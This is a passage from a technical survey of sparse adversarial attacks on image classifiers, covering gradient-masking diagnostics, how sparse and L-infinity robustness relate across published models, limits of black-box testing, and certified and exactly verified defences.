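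GRS's 3.4-point lead over Sparse-RS on sTRADES remains unexplained. Ranking pixels by gradient was worse than chance on that model, and choosing colours by the gradient's sign was no better than choosing them at random. Yet removing the gradient from either choice weakened the attack there too.

### When a failed gradient attack points to masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences, all from one conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, so following their gradients failed to find adversarial examples that existed. New attacks that stayed within each defence's stated limits defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The paper identifies three causes of gradient masking and a way to overcome each.

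- **Missing or wrong gradients.** For a step such as rounding, the attacker runs the real step when computing the output and uses the smooth substitute only when computing the gradient.
- **Randomness.** If the model alters its input at random, the gradient from one run can point the wrong way. The attacker averages the gradients over many runs.
- **Very long computations.** If the model runs an optimisation loop before it answers, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control on its way back through the loop. The attacker searches over a different variable that avoids the loop.

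A black-box attack that does better than a white-box one is a warning sign of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues list other signs: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, a much larger budget brings no more successes, or an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to check for masking by running a gradient-free attack, which should almost always do worse than the gradient attack, both on individual images and on average. This check can miss masking in models that behave randomly, because they also defeat most gradient-free attacks.

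The results at 10,000 steps allow this image-by-image check for sparse attacks. On the L2-trained model in the tables above, images that Sparse-RS broke after both versions of sparse PGD had failed made up only 0.2% of the test set. On sAT, they made up 38.4%. The L2-trained model therefore easily meets the standard of Carlini and colleagues, while sAT falls far short of it.

Adversarial training probably caused the failure on sAT, since the model was trained on the same attack that later got stuck on it. Zhong and Liu found the same pattern in a model trained with PGD0, which learned to resist that attack and very little else. At k = 20, its robust accuracy was 56.0% under PGD0, 9.9% under sparse PGD and 2.9% under Sparse-RS.

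A pixel budget makes the check harder to interpret, however, because black-box attacks can also do better on networks that were neither trained to resist attacks nor built to hide their gradients. Sparse-RS beat sparse PGD on such networks, including the CIFAR-10 network at k = 5 and ResNet-50 at k = 20. Croce and colleagues also tested JSMA-CE, a greedy attack that changes the pixels with the largest gradients, on an undefended VGG-16. It broke more images with gradients estimated from queries than with exact ones, leaving 50.4% robust accuracy instead of 57.4%.

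Zhong and Liu call all such cases gradient masking and attribute them to the non-convex budget, because the projection often moves a step far from the gradient's direction. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attributes them to the acceptance rule instead, on the evidence that GRS also uses gradients but reaches 34.8% on sAT, where sparse PGD stops at 75.0%. The two explanations are compatible, but the success of GRS suggests that a failure of sparse PGD alone does not show that a defence masks its gradients, since the failure may come from how sparse PGD uses them. In either case, the evaluator should discard the higher figure.

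Evaluators who can't run a gradient attack can still overestimate robustness if their search is weak. The gradients of ABS and Binary ABS, the two MNIST classifiers by Schott and colleagues described earlier, require too much computation, and Sparse-RS showed that both models were less robust than the Pointwise attack had suggested. Croce and colleagues also ran CornerSearch on them with 50,000 queries per image, which left 71% and 72% robust accuracy, compared with 45% and 49% for Sparse-RS. Sparse-RS used the same number of queries, split into five runs of 10,000, so its lead came from a better search. The researchers used only 100 test images, so each figure is uncertain by about ten points, but the gaps are more than twice that.

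These results don't establish gradient masking, which would take an attack with exact gradients.

### The diagnosis needs the same norm and the same budget

When a black-box attack breaks more images than a gradient-based attack, this is evidence of gradient masking only if both attacks search the same allowed set. If Sparse-RS breaks more images at k = 20 than PGD breaks at an epsilon of 8/255, the gradients could still be accurate, because the sparse set may contain more adversarial examples.

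A linear model makes this concrete, because its gradient is exact everywhere and can't mislead anyone. Let the margin of an image be 1, and let it depend on 3,072 values, one with a weight of 2 and the rest with weights of 0.001. The best L-infinity attack shifts every value by 8/255 and lowers the margin by

$$\frac{8}{255}\,(2 + 3071 \times 0.001) \approx 0.16$$

The margin is still 0.84, and PGD fails because no adversarial example exists within that budget. An attacker who may change one pixel can move the heavily weighted value across its whole range. If that value starts at the end of the range where the margin is largest, the margin falls by 2 and the model makes a mistake. A gradient attack with a one-pixel budget would find this change immediately.

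To check an L-infinity result for gradient masking, an evaluator should compare PGD with a black-box attack at the same epsilon, such as Square Attack. For a sparse result, the evaluator should compare sparse PGD or GRS with Sparse-RS at the same k, where k counts the same thing in both attacks, either pixels or colour values. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, on which Square Attack exposed masking under an L2 budget, also shows clear signs of masking under a sparse budget. At k = 15, Croce and Hein found that PGD0 left 60.0% robust accuracy and CornerSearch left 0%.

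## Does a sparse test predict robustness to small changes everywhere?

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 inputs, each of which can move by up to 1, and its margin on some example is 2. A sparse attacker who wants to change as few inputs as possible moves those with the largest weights as far as allowed. An L-infinity attacker moves every input by the same amount, so only the sum of the weights matters. The table gives the smallest change that reduces the margin to zero for three choices of weights.

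| Weights | Sum of weights | L-infinity distance | Inputs that must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weights of 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Four weights of 2.5, the rest zero | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| One weight of 2.5, the rest zero | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

Spreading the same total weight over 100 inputs instead of four leaves the L-infinity distance at 0.2 but raises the number of inputs that must change from one to 20. Removing three of the four heavy weights quadruples the L-infinity distance, and one input is still enough. Neither measure fixes the other. In symbols, with m for the margin and |w|₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th largest weight, ignoring signs, the two distances are

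$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{m}{\sum_i |w_i|}, \qquad k^* = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} |w|_{(i)} \ge m\Big\}$$

For a linear classifier, the two distances loosely limit each other. The 20 largest of 100 weights always make up at least a fifth of the total, so if shifting every input by 0.2 removes the margin, moving the 20 inputs with the largest weights by 1 does too. By the same argument, if an attacker can fool a linear classifier by shifting the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, changing the right 33 pixels is also enough. A classifier that withstands every change to 20 pixels also withstands every shift up to about 5/255. These results assume that each value can move by 1 in the harmful direction. A mid-grey value can move by only 0.5, which weakens the guarantee.

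A neural network has no such guarantee, because its slopes change as the input changes. So whether a result under one budget carries over to the other depends on the networks people train in practice.

### Two black-box attacks on the same networks

Kotyan and Vargas tested this on CIFAR-10 with seven network architectures and three defences. Both attacks are black-box and use the same optimiser, CMA-ES, which draws candidate changes from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly moves it towards the best ones. One attack may change 1, 3, 5 or 10 pixels. The other may shift every pixel value by up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps out of 255. Since neither attack uses gradients, a difference between their results can't come from different access to the model. The table gives success rates on 100 random images.

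| Network | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 5/255 everywhere | 10/255 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 73% | 85% | 76% | 83% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 66% | 86% | 25% | 57% |
| CapsNet | 49% | 57% | 72% | 97% |

Ten pixels and 10/255 are different kinds of limit, so comparing 86% with 57% tells us little by itself. Comparing with the ordinary ResNet is more useful, because it shows that adversarial training with PGD under an L-infinity budget cut the success rate at 10/255 from 83% to 57% but left the ten-pixel success rate unchanged. The 57% is also plausible, since at 8/255, a slightly smaller budget, AutoAttack fools Mądry's CIFAR-10 model on about half of the images the model classifies correctly.

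CapsNet, which groups its neurons into small vectors and routes information between them, shows the opposite pattern, but that result is less certain. Its sparse figures match those from an earlier test with differential evolution, while CMA-ES reached only 41% with ten pixels. The choice of optimiser matters even more under the L-infinity budget. At 10/255, differential evolution succeeded on 23% of images and CMA-ES on 97%. If Kotyan and Vargas had used differential evolution for both attacks, CapsNet would have looked more vulnerable to sparse changes than to dense ones. The successful attacks show that CapsNet is fragile at 10/255, but the only evidence that it resists sparse changes is that searches failed.

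Those failures deserve suspicion, because the study's own check with gradient attacks went badly. PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255 fooled the ordinary ResNet on only 55% of images. A network with no defence normally has no robust accuracy left at that budget, and RobustBench lists its standard CIFAR-10 model at 0%. FGSM, which takes a single step, succeeded on 52% of images, and DeepFool, which searches for the nearest misclassified image with no fixed limit on the size of the change, succeeded on 58%. The black-box attack succeeded on 74% with a budget of only 3/255.

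Athalye and colleagues list these signs as symptoms of gradient masking, but nobody had tried to defend this network. A likely cause is that very confident predictions make the gradient vanish, though Kotyan and Vargas don't investigate this. They conclude that the ResNet is much more robust to existing attacks than to theirs. If the network's probabilities were that close to 0 and 1, they would also have changed too little to guide the black-box searches well, which could explain why those searches also stopped at 83% to 85%.

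This weakens one of Kotyan and Vargas's main arguments for testing both budgets. The two attacks had almost the same success rate on the ordinary ResNet at the largest budgets, yet only one of them succeeded on about 17% of the images. Kotyan and Vargas infer that the two budgets expose different weaknesses. But when *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran sAA with ten pixels on another ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the attack failed on only 0.1% of images. If Kotyan and Vargas's ResNet is similar, nearly every image has adversarial examples of both kinds, and the 17% are mostly images where one attack failed to find an example that exists.

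The study also contains evidence that suggests a sparse test does predict robustness to small changes everywhere. Kotyan and Vargas raised both budgets as far as 127 and summarised each network's results as an area, which is larger when images need larger changes to fool the network. Six of the seven undefended architectures rank in the same order under both budgets. The exception, CapsNet, ranks first for sparse changes and fourth for L-infinity changes. The rank correlation over all seven is 0.79, where 1 means identical orders, 0 no relation and −1 opposite orders. Some of that agreement may not reflect robustness, because network outputs that hinder one attack's search probably hinder the other's too.

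### Robust models under both budgets

Stronger attacks on adversarially trained models give much clearer evidence. The table combines robust accuracy, in percent, from two sources. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 8/255, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran sparse attacks with 20 pixels. The last column counts an image as broken if either sAA or GRS broke it. Scionis and colleagues list models by author and training norm, so pairing the results assumes that both groups tested the same version of each model.

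| Model | Budget used in training | AutoAttack, 8/255 | sAA, 20 pixels | sAA and GRS, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui | L-infinity | 67.8 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Wang | L-infinity | 67.8 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Gowal | L-infinity | 58.6 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Rade | L2 | 44.1 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Sehwag | L2 | 39.2 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| sAT | sparse | 0.0 | 35.2 | 31.9 |
| sTRADES | sparse | 0.0 | 61.3 | 56.3 |

A model that withstands L-infinity changes of 8/255 on two thirds of images can still fail on about 95% of images when 20 pixels change. All five L-infinity models in the sparse tests kept between 5.2% and 8.9% accuracy under sAA. Better L-infinity training doesn't seem to help much against sparse attacks. Cui's and Wang's models are nine points more accurate than Gowal's at 8/255 but slightly less accurate at 20 pixels.

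However, L-infinity training does bring some robustness to sparse attacks. The ordinary network in the same tests kept 5.7% robust accuracy with five changed pixels and 0.1% with ten, so the L-infinity models withstand 20 changed pixels about as well as an ordinary network withstands five. A gain of that size would be easy to miss with 100 images and a weaker search, which may be why adversarial training seemed to make no difference at ten pixels in Kotyan and Vargas's tests.

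A model can do well on a sparse test and still have no robustness to small changes everywhere. The two models that Zhong and Liu trained against sparse attacks have no robust accuracy at 8/255, which is no better than an undefended network. AutoAttack needed very little computation to show this, and a weak attack can't explain the result, because it would only make the models look more robust. Yet one of them, sTRADES, had withstood a strong 20-pixel test on more than half of the images.

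Smaller dense changes also defeat sAT and sTRADES. Under the usual L2 budget of 0.5, sAT kept 0.9% robust accuracy and sTRADES 7.4%, and under the usual L1 budget of 12, they kept 0.0% and 0.2%. sTRADES fails under this L1 budget even though the budget is only enough to flip four pixels from black to white, and sTRADES withstands changes to 20 pixels on most images. On any image that truly withstands every 20-pixel change, the L1 attack must have spread its budget over more than 20 pixels, changing each by less.

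A model's performance on a sparse test depends strongly on the budget it was trained for. Zhong and Liu ran sAA with a 20-pixel limit on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Models trained for L-infinity kept 5% to 7% robust accuracy, models trained for L2 kept 5% to 14%, and the two trained for L1 kept about 17%. An ordinary network kept none. The two models trained with PGD0 kept only 2.4% and 4.5%.

A defence from 2025 suggests that a sparse test may not predict robustness to small changes everywhere, but the evidence is thin. In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) train a network so that the gradient of the loss at each layer points in the same direction as the layer's output. A small change at right angles to that direction should then barely affect the loss. On CIFAR-10, the network kept 77.9% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 53.2% for one trained with PGD. Lin and colleagues report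 that all six of their networks were similarly vulnerable to a one-pixel attack, and suggest that gradient-based training methods may not protect against attacks that don't use gradients.

Lin and colleagues show the one-pixel weakness with a single altered image and give no success rates. They attribute it to the attack's not using gradients, but this is hard to reconcile with their results for Square Attack, which also uses no gradients but changes the whole image. Under that attack, their network kept 57.3% accuracy, and the PGD-trained one kept 27.9%. If the weakness is real, the sparsity of the change is a likelier cause than the missing gradients. In their L-infinity results, every network, including the undefended one, kept about 86% to 88% accuracy under AutoAttack. But AutoAttack normally includes targeted APGD, which alone reduced accuracy to 0% for the undefended network and 19.4%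 for DeepDefense, so something was evidently wrong with the AutoAttack runs.

### How far the rankings agree

A sparse test could show which of two models is more robust to L-infinity changes even if it poorly predicts how robust each one is. Scionis and colleagues ran the widest test of this, using minimum-norm attacks under four norms on 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models, with 1,000 images for each. Their score for a model is in effect the average size of the smallest change that fools it, counting images it already gets wrong as zero. They express this as a percentage of the average for an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the best real model for that image. Since the score covers all budgets, the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of k or epsilon.

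The CIFAR-10 rankings differ greatly between norms. A model by Gowal and colleagues ranks first under L-infinity and 13th under L0. The sTRADES model ranks first under L0 and 18th under L-infinity, and sAT ranks fourth under L0 and 19th under L-infinity. Scionis and colleagues conclude that doing well under one norm doesn't guarantee doing well under another. They don't report correlations, so the table uses the published scores to give the rank correlation between the L0 ranking and each of the others.

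| Models | L0 and L1 | L0 and L2 | L0 and L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 CIFAR-10 models | 0.51 | 0.40 | −0.36 |
| The same without sAT and sTRADES | 0.93 | 0.79 | −0.22 |
| The 12 CIFAR-10 models trained only for L-infinity | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| All 10 ImageNet models | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

On CIFAR-10, choosing the model with the better sparse score would be slightly worse than choosing at random if the goal were L-infinity robustness. With so few models, chance could explain any of the three CIFAR-10 correlations with L-infinity robustness. None of them shows the strong positive relation that a sparse test would need to substitute for an L-infinity test.

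Differences in training explain most of the disagreement. The seven highest-ranked models under L0 were all trained for something other than L-infinity alone, while the 11 highest-ranked under L-infinity were all trained only for L-infinity. Mixing the groups therefore produces a negative correlation, even though the correlation within the L-infinity group is weakly positive, at 0.40. That figure depends partly on one model that ranks last under both norms. Among the other 11, the correlation is 0.22.

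The L0 and L-infinity rankings agree much better for the ten ImageNet models, all of which were trained for L-infinity. Under L0, the models fall into two groups, with five scoring between 63.5 and 73.8 and five between 8.9 and 21.3. The stronger group also does better under L-infinity, except that two models with close scores swap places. Within the stronger group, the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.2. A sparse test would therefore have separated the good ImageNet models from the poor ones but been little help in choosing among the good ones.

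The fixed-budget tests show a similar split. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that the robust ImageNet transformer XCiT kept 28.4% robust accuracy at 50 pixels under sAA, while three robust convolutional networks kept between 4.2% and 7.6%. The transformer also scored higher than comparable models by the same research groups under AutoAttack at 4/255. Some of this agreement may come from accuracy on unaltered images. An image that a model misclassifies before any attack counts as zero in its average, so fewer such errors raise its score under every norm.

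The L0 scores have two weaknesses. First, they come only from gradient-based attacks, and sparse gradient attacks work badly on sAT and sTRADES, so the scores probably overstate both models' robustness. The score for sAT was still falling as the attacks got more compute, from 60.3 with 4,000 passes per image to 56.8 with 12,000. The correlation with L-infinity stays negative without these two models, so the lack of agreement doesn't depend on them. Second, the scores are based on the number of changed colour values, whereas sAA counts pixels, and a ranking by pixels could differ somewhat.

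### L1 attacks: concentrated by habit, not always by need

The L0 ranking predicts L1 robustness much better, with a correlation of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 when sAT and sTRADES are excluded. This makes sense if the loss is close to linear. An L1 budget limits the total change, so the attacker gains most by changing the values where the loss is steepest, which often means making a few large changes.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested whether L1 attacks need those large changes. It kept the L1 budget fixed and capped how far any single value could move, tightening the cap in steps from 1, which is no restriction, to 2/255. The attacks searched within the cap, so they could move the lost change to other values. Clipping a finished change worked far worse. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, one attack succeeded 3.8% of the time when its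 changes were clipped afterwards and 91.9% of the time when it searched within the cap.

In all 18 tested combinations of three L1 attacks and six ordinary networks, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate with a cap of 32/255 or less on the change to any single value, and the median was 97%. The typical largest change to a single value fell by 80%, and the attacks changed nearly three times as many values. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an L1 budget of 20, for example, the L1 version of APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. Using the whole budget under that cap requires changing at least 1,275 values.

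In eight of the 18 combinations, the cap was no larger than the usual L-infinity budget for the dataset, so the adversarial examples found there lie within both an L1 limit and a standard L-infinity limit. Ordinary networks are thus so fragile that an attacker who cannot make large changes can usually cause the same failure with many small ones. A successful sparse attack on an undefended network may therefore coincide with L-infinity weakness simply because nearly all such networks have both weaknesses.

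Adversarial training can break this link. On two transformers trained for L-infinity, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, the L1 version of APGD lost more than 5% of its success rate even under the loosest cap, 64/255. This would be expected if L-infinity training had blocked many attacks that use small changes but not those that use large ones. But a second attack, SLIDE, kept 97% of its success rate on the CIFAR-10 model with a cap of 64/255, and all of it on the ImageNet model with a cap of 4/255. These attacks succeeded on less than a third of images even without a cap, so they are a limited guide to the models' remaining weaknesses. Shirian and colleagues conclude that no single cap suits every model and attack.

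### Can one model resist both?

Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that, for some data, robustness to sparse changes conflicts with robustness to small changes everywhere. Their construction has two equally common classes, plus and minus. One strong input is usually +1 for plus and −1 for minus. Many weak inputs are each only slightly correlated with the class, but together they identify it almost perfectly.

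Suppose there are 1,000 weak inputs, each equal to 0.1 for plus or −0.1 for minus, with added random noise of standard deviation 1. Their sum averages 100 or −100, with a standard deviation of about 32, so a classifier that adds them up is right 99.9% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reverse that classifier's answers by shifting every weak input from an average of 0.1 to −0.1, but can barely move the strong input. A sparse attacker hardly affects the sum by changing one weak input, but can reverse any classifier that relies on the strong input by changing that input from +1 to −1.

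Combining the two clues doesn't help. If the L-infinity attacker shifts the weak inputs of a plus example, the result has a strong input that points to plus and weak inputs that point to minus. If the sparse attacker flips the strong input of a minus example, the result looks exactly the same. No classifier can label both correctly, so in this construction the robust accuracies under the two attacks can add up to at most 100%. Tramèr and Boneh state the theorem for L1 and L-infinity, but the L1 attack changes only one input, so the argument also covers a sparse attack limited to one input.

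The theorem shows that no training method can guarantee robustness under both budgets for every kind of data, even with unlimited computing power. However, it concerns data built to produce the conflict and doesn't show that photographs are like this. People can usually recognise a photograph after either kind of change, which suggests that images contain enough information to resist both.

Multi steepest descent (MSD), introduced by Maini, Wong and Kolter in 2020, is nevertheless one of the methods that try to train for several norms at once. At each step of the training attack, MSD tries one move suited to L1, one to L2 and one to L-infinity, and keeps the move that raises the loss most. Scionis and colleagues tested Maini's model, and the table compares it with models trained for one budget. The first three result columns give robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack, and the last gives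 the L0 score.

| Model | Budget used in training | L1, 12 | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 | L0 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 41.3 | 58.9 | 35.5 | 64.6 |
| Jiang | L1 | 52.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 63.4 |
| Rade | L2 | 43.1 | 77.1 | 44.1 | 50.1 |
| Cui | L-infinity | 10.3 | 70.9 | 67.8 | 37.4 |
| sTRADES | sparse | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 72.2 |

Maini's model has no severe weakness under any of the four norms, and it ranks second under L0 although its training included no sparse attack. But it ranks 15th of 20 under L-infinity, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is little more than half that of Cui's model. Unlike sTRADES, it combines a good sparse result with some L-infinity robustness. Yet the L0 scores of Maini's model and sTRADES differ by less than eight points, so an evaluator could not have predicted from those scores alone which of the two would fail completely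 at 8/255.

Jiang's model raises doubts about how much the extra norms contributed. Although trained for L1 alone, it matches or beats Maini's model in all three AutoAttack tests and comes close under L0. Jiang's model is also three years newer, however, so better training methods may account for its lead. Its robustness under several norms comes with lower accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which Zhong and Liu report as 76.2%, compared with 92.2% for Cui's model.

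## What does surviving a sparse test prove?

A sparse attack can miss an adversarial example because the query limit is too low, a random search fails by chance, or the defence interferes with the queries. Sparse attacks that use gradients can also fail because of gradient masking. If the test set is small, it may contain few of the vulnerable images.

### Misses that show up in the results

Published results sometimes show that an attack missed an adversarial example. When Kotyan and Vargas searched for one-pixel changes that fool an ordinary ResNet, differential evolution succeeded on 24 of 100 images and CMA-ES on 12, with about the same number of evaluations. If both ran on the same images, differential evolution found adversarial examples for at least 12 images on which CMA-ES failed.

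In their results, the attack on total variance minimisation, a defence that simplifies each image before the network classifies it, succeeded on 16% of images with one changed pixel but on only 12% with three. An attacker who may change three pixels can change just one, so the true success rate can't fall as the pixel budget grows. The three-pixel search has to set 15 numbers instead of five, which makes a good combination harder to find. Evaluators can avoid this kind of error by counting an image broken at one budget as broken at every larger budget.

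### Defences that disrupt the queries

Sparse-RS compares the margins of nearly identical images, so a little randomness can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a defence adds noise to every input, giving the measured margin a standard deviation of 0.2 between queries, and a good swap lowers the true margin by 0.05. An attack that measures the margin once before and once after the swap will detect the improvement only 57% of the time.

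Sparse-RS does worse than that because it compares each new reading with the lowest one so far, which is probably low partly by luck. If that reading was 0.4 below the true margin, Sparse-RS accepts the good swap only 4% of the time. By averaging 100 readings per image, the attack would detect 96% of such improvements, but it would need 100 times as many queries.

A service can hide the same information by altering its scores. If a swap lowers the correct class's probability from 0.9991 to 0.9987 and the service rounds to two decimal places, the attacker sees 1.00 both times. Sparse-RS then rejects the swap and never accumulates the pixels that together would have changed the label.

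Some services instead look for repeated queries. When Sparse-RS changes 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, every query shares at least 1,004 of its 1,024 pixels with the original, and any two queries differ in at most 40 pixels. A service that stores recent inputs can detect these similar queries and block the account or return false answers.

Rounding and query detection don't fix any of the classifier's errors, and noise too weak to affect its ordinary accuracy probably leaves most of them. An attacker who finds an adversarial example another way, such as by attacking a substitute model, needs to submit it only once.

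In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) left query-based attacks out of their tests, citing evidence that a little random noise may stop them. They instead used substitute models to attack nine published defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network. The study doesn't measure how the same defences perform against query-based attacks, so it can't show how much a query-based test would have overstated their robustness. The attacks were also not limited to a few pixels.

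An evaluator who has the model can avoid these problems by averaging out the noise, reading the unrounded scores and switching off the detector.

### How much of the search space a test can cover

For very small budgets, an evaluator can try every combination, so the result doesn't depend on luck in the search. The table shows the number of ways to change pixels of a 32 by 32 image to the eight extreme colours that CornerSearch uses. The times assume 10,000 model evaluations per second.

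| Pixels changed | Combinations | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.8 seconds |
| 2 | 34 million | 56 minutes |
| 3 | 91 billion | 106 days |
| 4 | 1.9 × 10^14 | 590 years |
| 5 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 965,000 years |

With five pixels, a run of 10,000 queries tests about one combination in 30 trillion. Sparse-RS often succeeds anyway because many combinations work and it uses the margin to move towards them. But a failed run directly rules out almost none of the combinations.

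Even the complete one-pixel check doesn't test intermediate colours. In a linear model the most damaging colour is always an extreme one, but in a neural network it can be an intermediate one. For example, suppose a greyscale pixel with brightness t gives a margin of 1 − 6t + 6t². The margin is 1 when the pixel is black (t = 0) or white (t = 1), so the model is right in both cases. At mid-grey (t = 0.5) the margin is −0.5, so the model is wrong.

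### How many images does a "1-pixel-safe" label need?

A test on a sample of images also has a sampling error. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% interval for the share it would break among all images is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When the success rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 images and about three with 1,000. When Kotyan and Vargas attacked the ResNet on a different set of images, the one-pixel success rate was 29% instead of 12%. The choice of images alone would rarely produce a 17-point gap, so the search probably varied between the runs as well.

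One proposed set of robustness levels includes the label "1-pixel-safe" for models on which a one-pixel attack has a 0% success rate. No model in the same study qualified, and the closest, a DenseNet, failed on 9% of images. But a model could qualify on a test of 100 images without being safe. If 1% of all images are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 will include none of them 37% of the time.

If an attack fails on all 100 images tested, an evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3%. Up to about 300 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set could still be vulnerable. If the attack finds only half of the adversarial examples that exist, the limit doubles to 6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, even a perfect attack would have to fail on all of about 3,000 images.

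The exhaustive check is a better basis for the label. At 10,000 evaluations per second, an evaluator could try all 8,192 extreme-colour changes on every image in the CIFAR-10 test set in about two and a quarter hours. A model that passed would be safe from those changes on those images, and the result wouldn't depend on sampling or on the luck of a search.

### Certificates from partly hidden images

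Larger budgets need a certificate, because nobody can check every combination of pixel changes. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain one by changing how the classifier predicts. They hide all but a few randomly chosen pixels, classify what remains with a neural network, and repeat this many times with different pixels. The class with the most votes is the prediction. They train the network on such partly hidden images and give hidden pixels a value that does not represent any colour.

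An altered pixel can influence a vote only if it is one of the visible pixels. If an image has ten pixels and the network sees two at a time, there are 45 possible views. Each pixel appears in nine of them, so changing one pixel can change at most nine votes. If the correct class originally had 40 votes, it keeps at least 31, which is still a majority. Two changed pixels affect 17 views and leave at least 23 votes, just enough for a majority. Three affect 24 views and could leave only 16 votes, so the certificate covers two pixels.

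For an image of d pixels with s visible at a time, an attacker who changes k pixels can alter any class's share of the votes by at most

$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{d-k}{s}}{\binom{d}{s}}$$

The prediction is safe if the correct class's share exceeds one half by more than Δ. This argument doesn't depend on how the network or the attack works, so it also covers white-box attacks and attacks that don't exist yet.

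Real images have too many views to count, so Levine and Feizi estimate the vote share from 10,000 random ones. Because the share is an estimate, each certificate holds with 95% confidence. The table shows their results at the settings that gave the highest median certificate, along with the accuracy of an ordinary network. Images that the model gets wrong count toward the median as having no certificate.

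| Dataset | Pixels visible | Accuracy | Ordinary network's accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

Showing more pixels makes the votes more accurate, but an altered pixel can then affect more of them. On MNIST, raising the number of visible pixels from 45 to 100 increased accuracy to 98.8% and halved the median certificate to four pixels.

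Levine and Feizi also attacked the MNIST model with the label-only attack Pointwise. They used 10,000 random views for every query to keep the answers stable, which took so much computation that they could test only 275 images. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, whereas the median certificate covers changes of up to eight. The number of pixels needed to fool the model on a typical image is therefore between nine and 31.

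Both ends of that range are probably loose. On other models, Sparse-RS later succeeded on many images where Pointwise had failed, so a better attack might need fewer than 31 pixels. The certificate has a maximum that doesn't depend on how robust the model is. With 45 visible pixels, at least one of 12 altered pixels appears in 51% of the views, so even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 11.

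### Tighter bounds on the votes

In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked for larger certificates from the same voting scheme. Each vote share is a whole number of views divided by the total, so they rounded the estimated lower bounds up and the upper bounds down to the nearest possible values. This can never shrink the certificate, but it made a negligible difference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

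Estimating the runner-up's votes directly helped more. The simpler rule requires the correct class to have a majority, because all the other votes could go to one rival. Suppose 50 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image are visible in each view, and the correct class has 45% of the votes while its closest rival has 10%. The simpler rule gives no certificate, but an attacker would have to close a gap of 35 percentage points. Changing three pixels affects at most about 14% of the views, and switching all of those votes from the correct class to the rival would close the gap by only 28 points. The rule that uses the runner-up's votes therefore certifies the prediction against changes to any three pixels.

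With this change, the share of images that the model classified correctly with a five-pixel certificate rose from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet. Each certificate used 100,000 random views and held with 99.9% confidence. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had only 5.7% robust accuracy when Sparse-AutoAttack could change five pixels, so the voting scheme does protect the model, but it takes much more computation and greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

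An L2 certificate also covers every one-pixel change if its radius is at least 1.73, the L2 size of the largest possible change to one pixel. The best L2 certificates in the same comparison covered every one-pixel change on only 11.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 74.6% for the voting scheme.

Jia and colleagues prove that their bound for a single predicted class is the best possible without further assumptions about the network. For any larger number of changed pixels, there is some network with the same vote shares in which the predicted class would lose its lead or tie, so a larger certificate from this scheme requires information about the particular network.

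Some certified defences give pixel certificates that hold with certainty. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) introduces one such classifier, Box-NN. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Box-NN gave better certificates than Levine and Feizi's method for most pixel budgets.

### Exact verification of ordinary networks

Exact verification examines a classifier's weights without modifying the classifier. Given enough time, it either proves that no change within the budget alters the prediction or finds one that does.

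A verifier first constructs a linear function that never exceeds the true margin in the allowed set. Because the function is linear, the verifier can easily find its lowest value after any k pixels change. It calculates how far each pixel alone could lower the function and subtracts the k largest amounts from the starting value. If the function starts at 9 and the largest possible reductions are 5, 3, 2 and 1, changing two pixels can lower it to 1 at worst. The true margin is at least as high, so no two-pixel change can fool the model.

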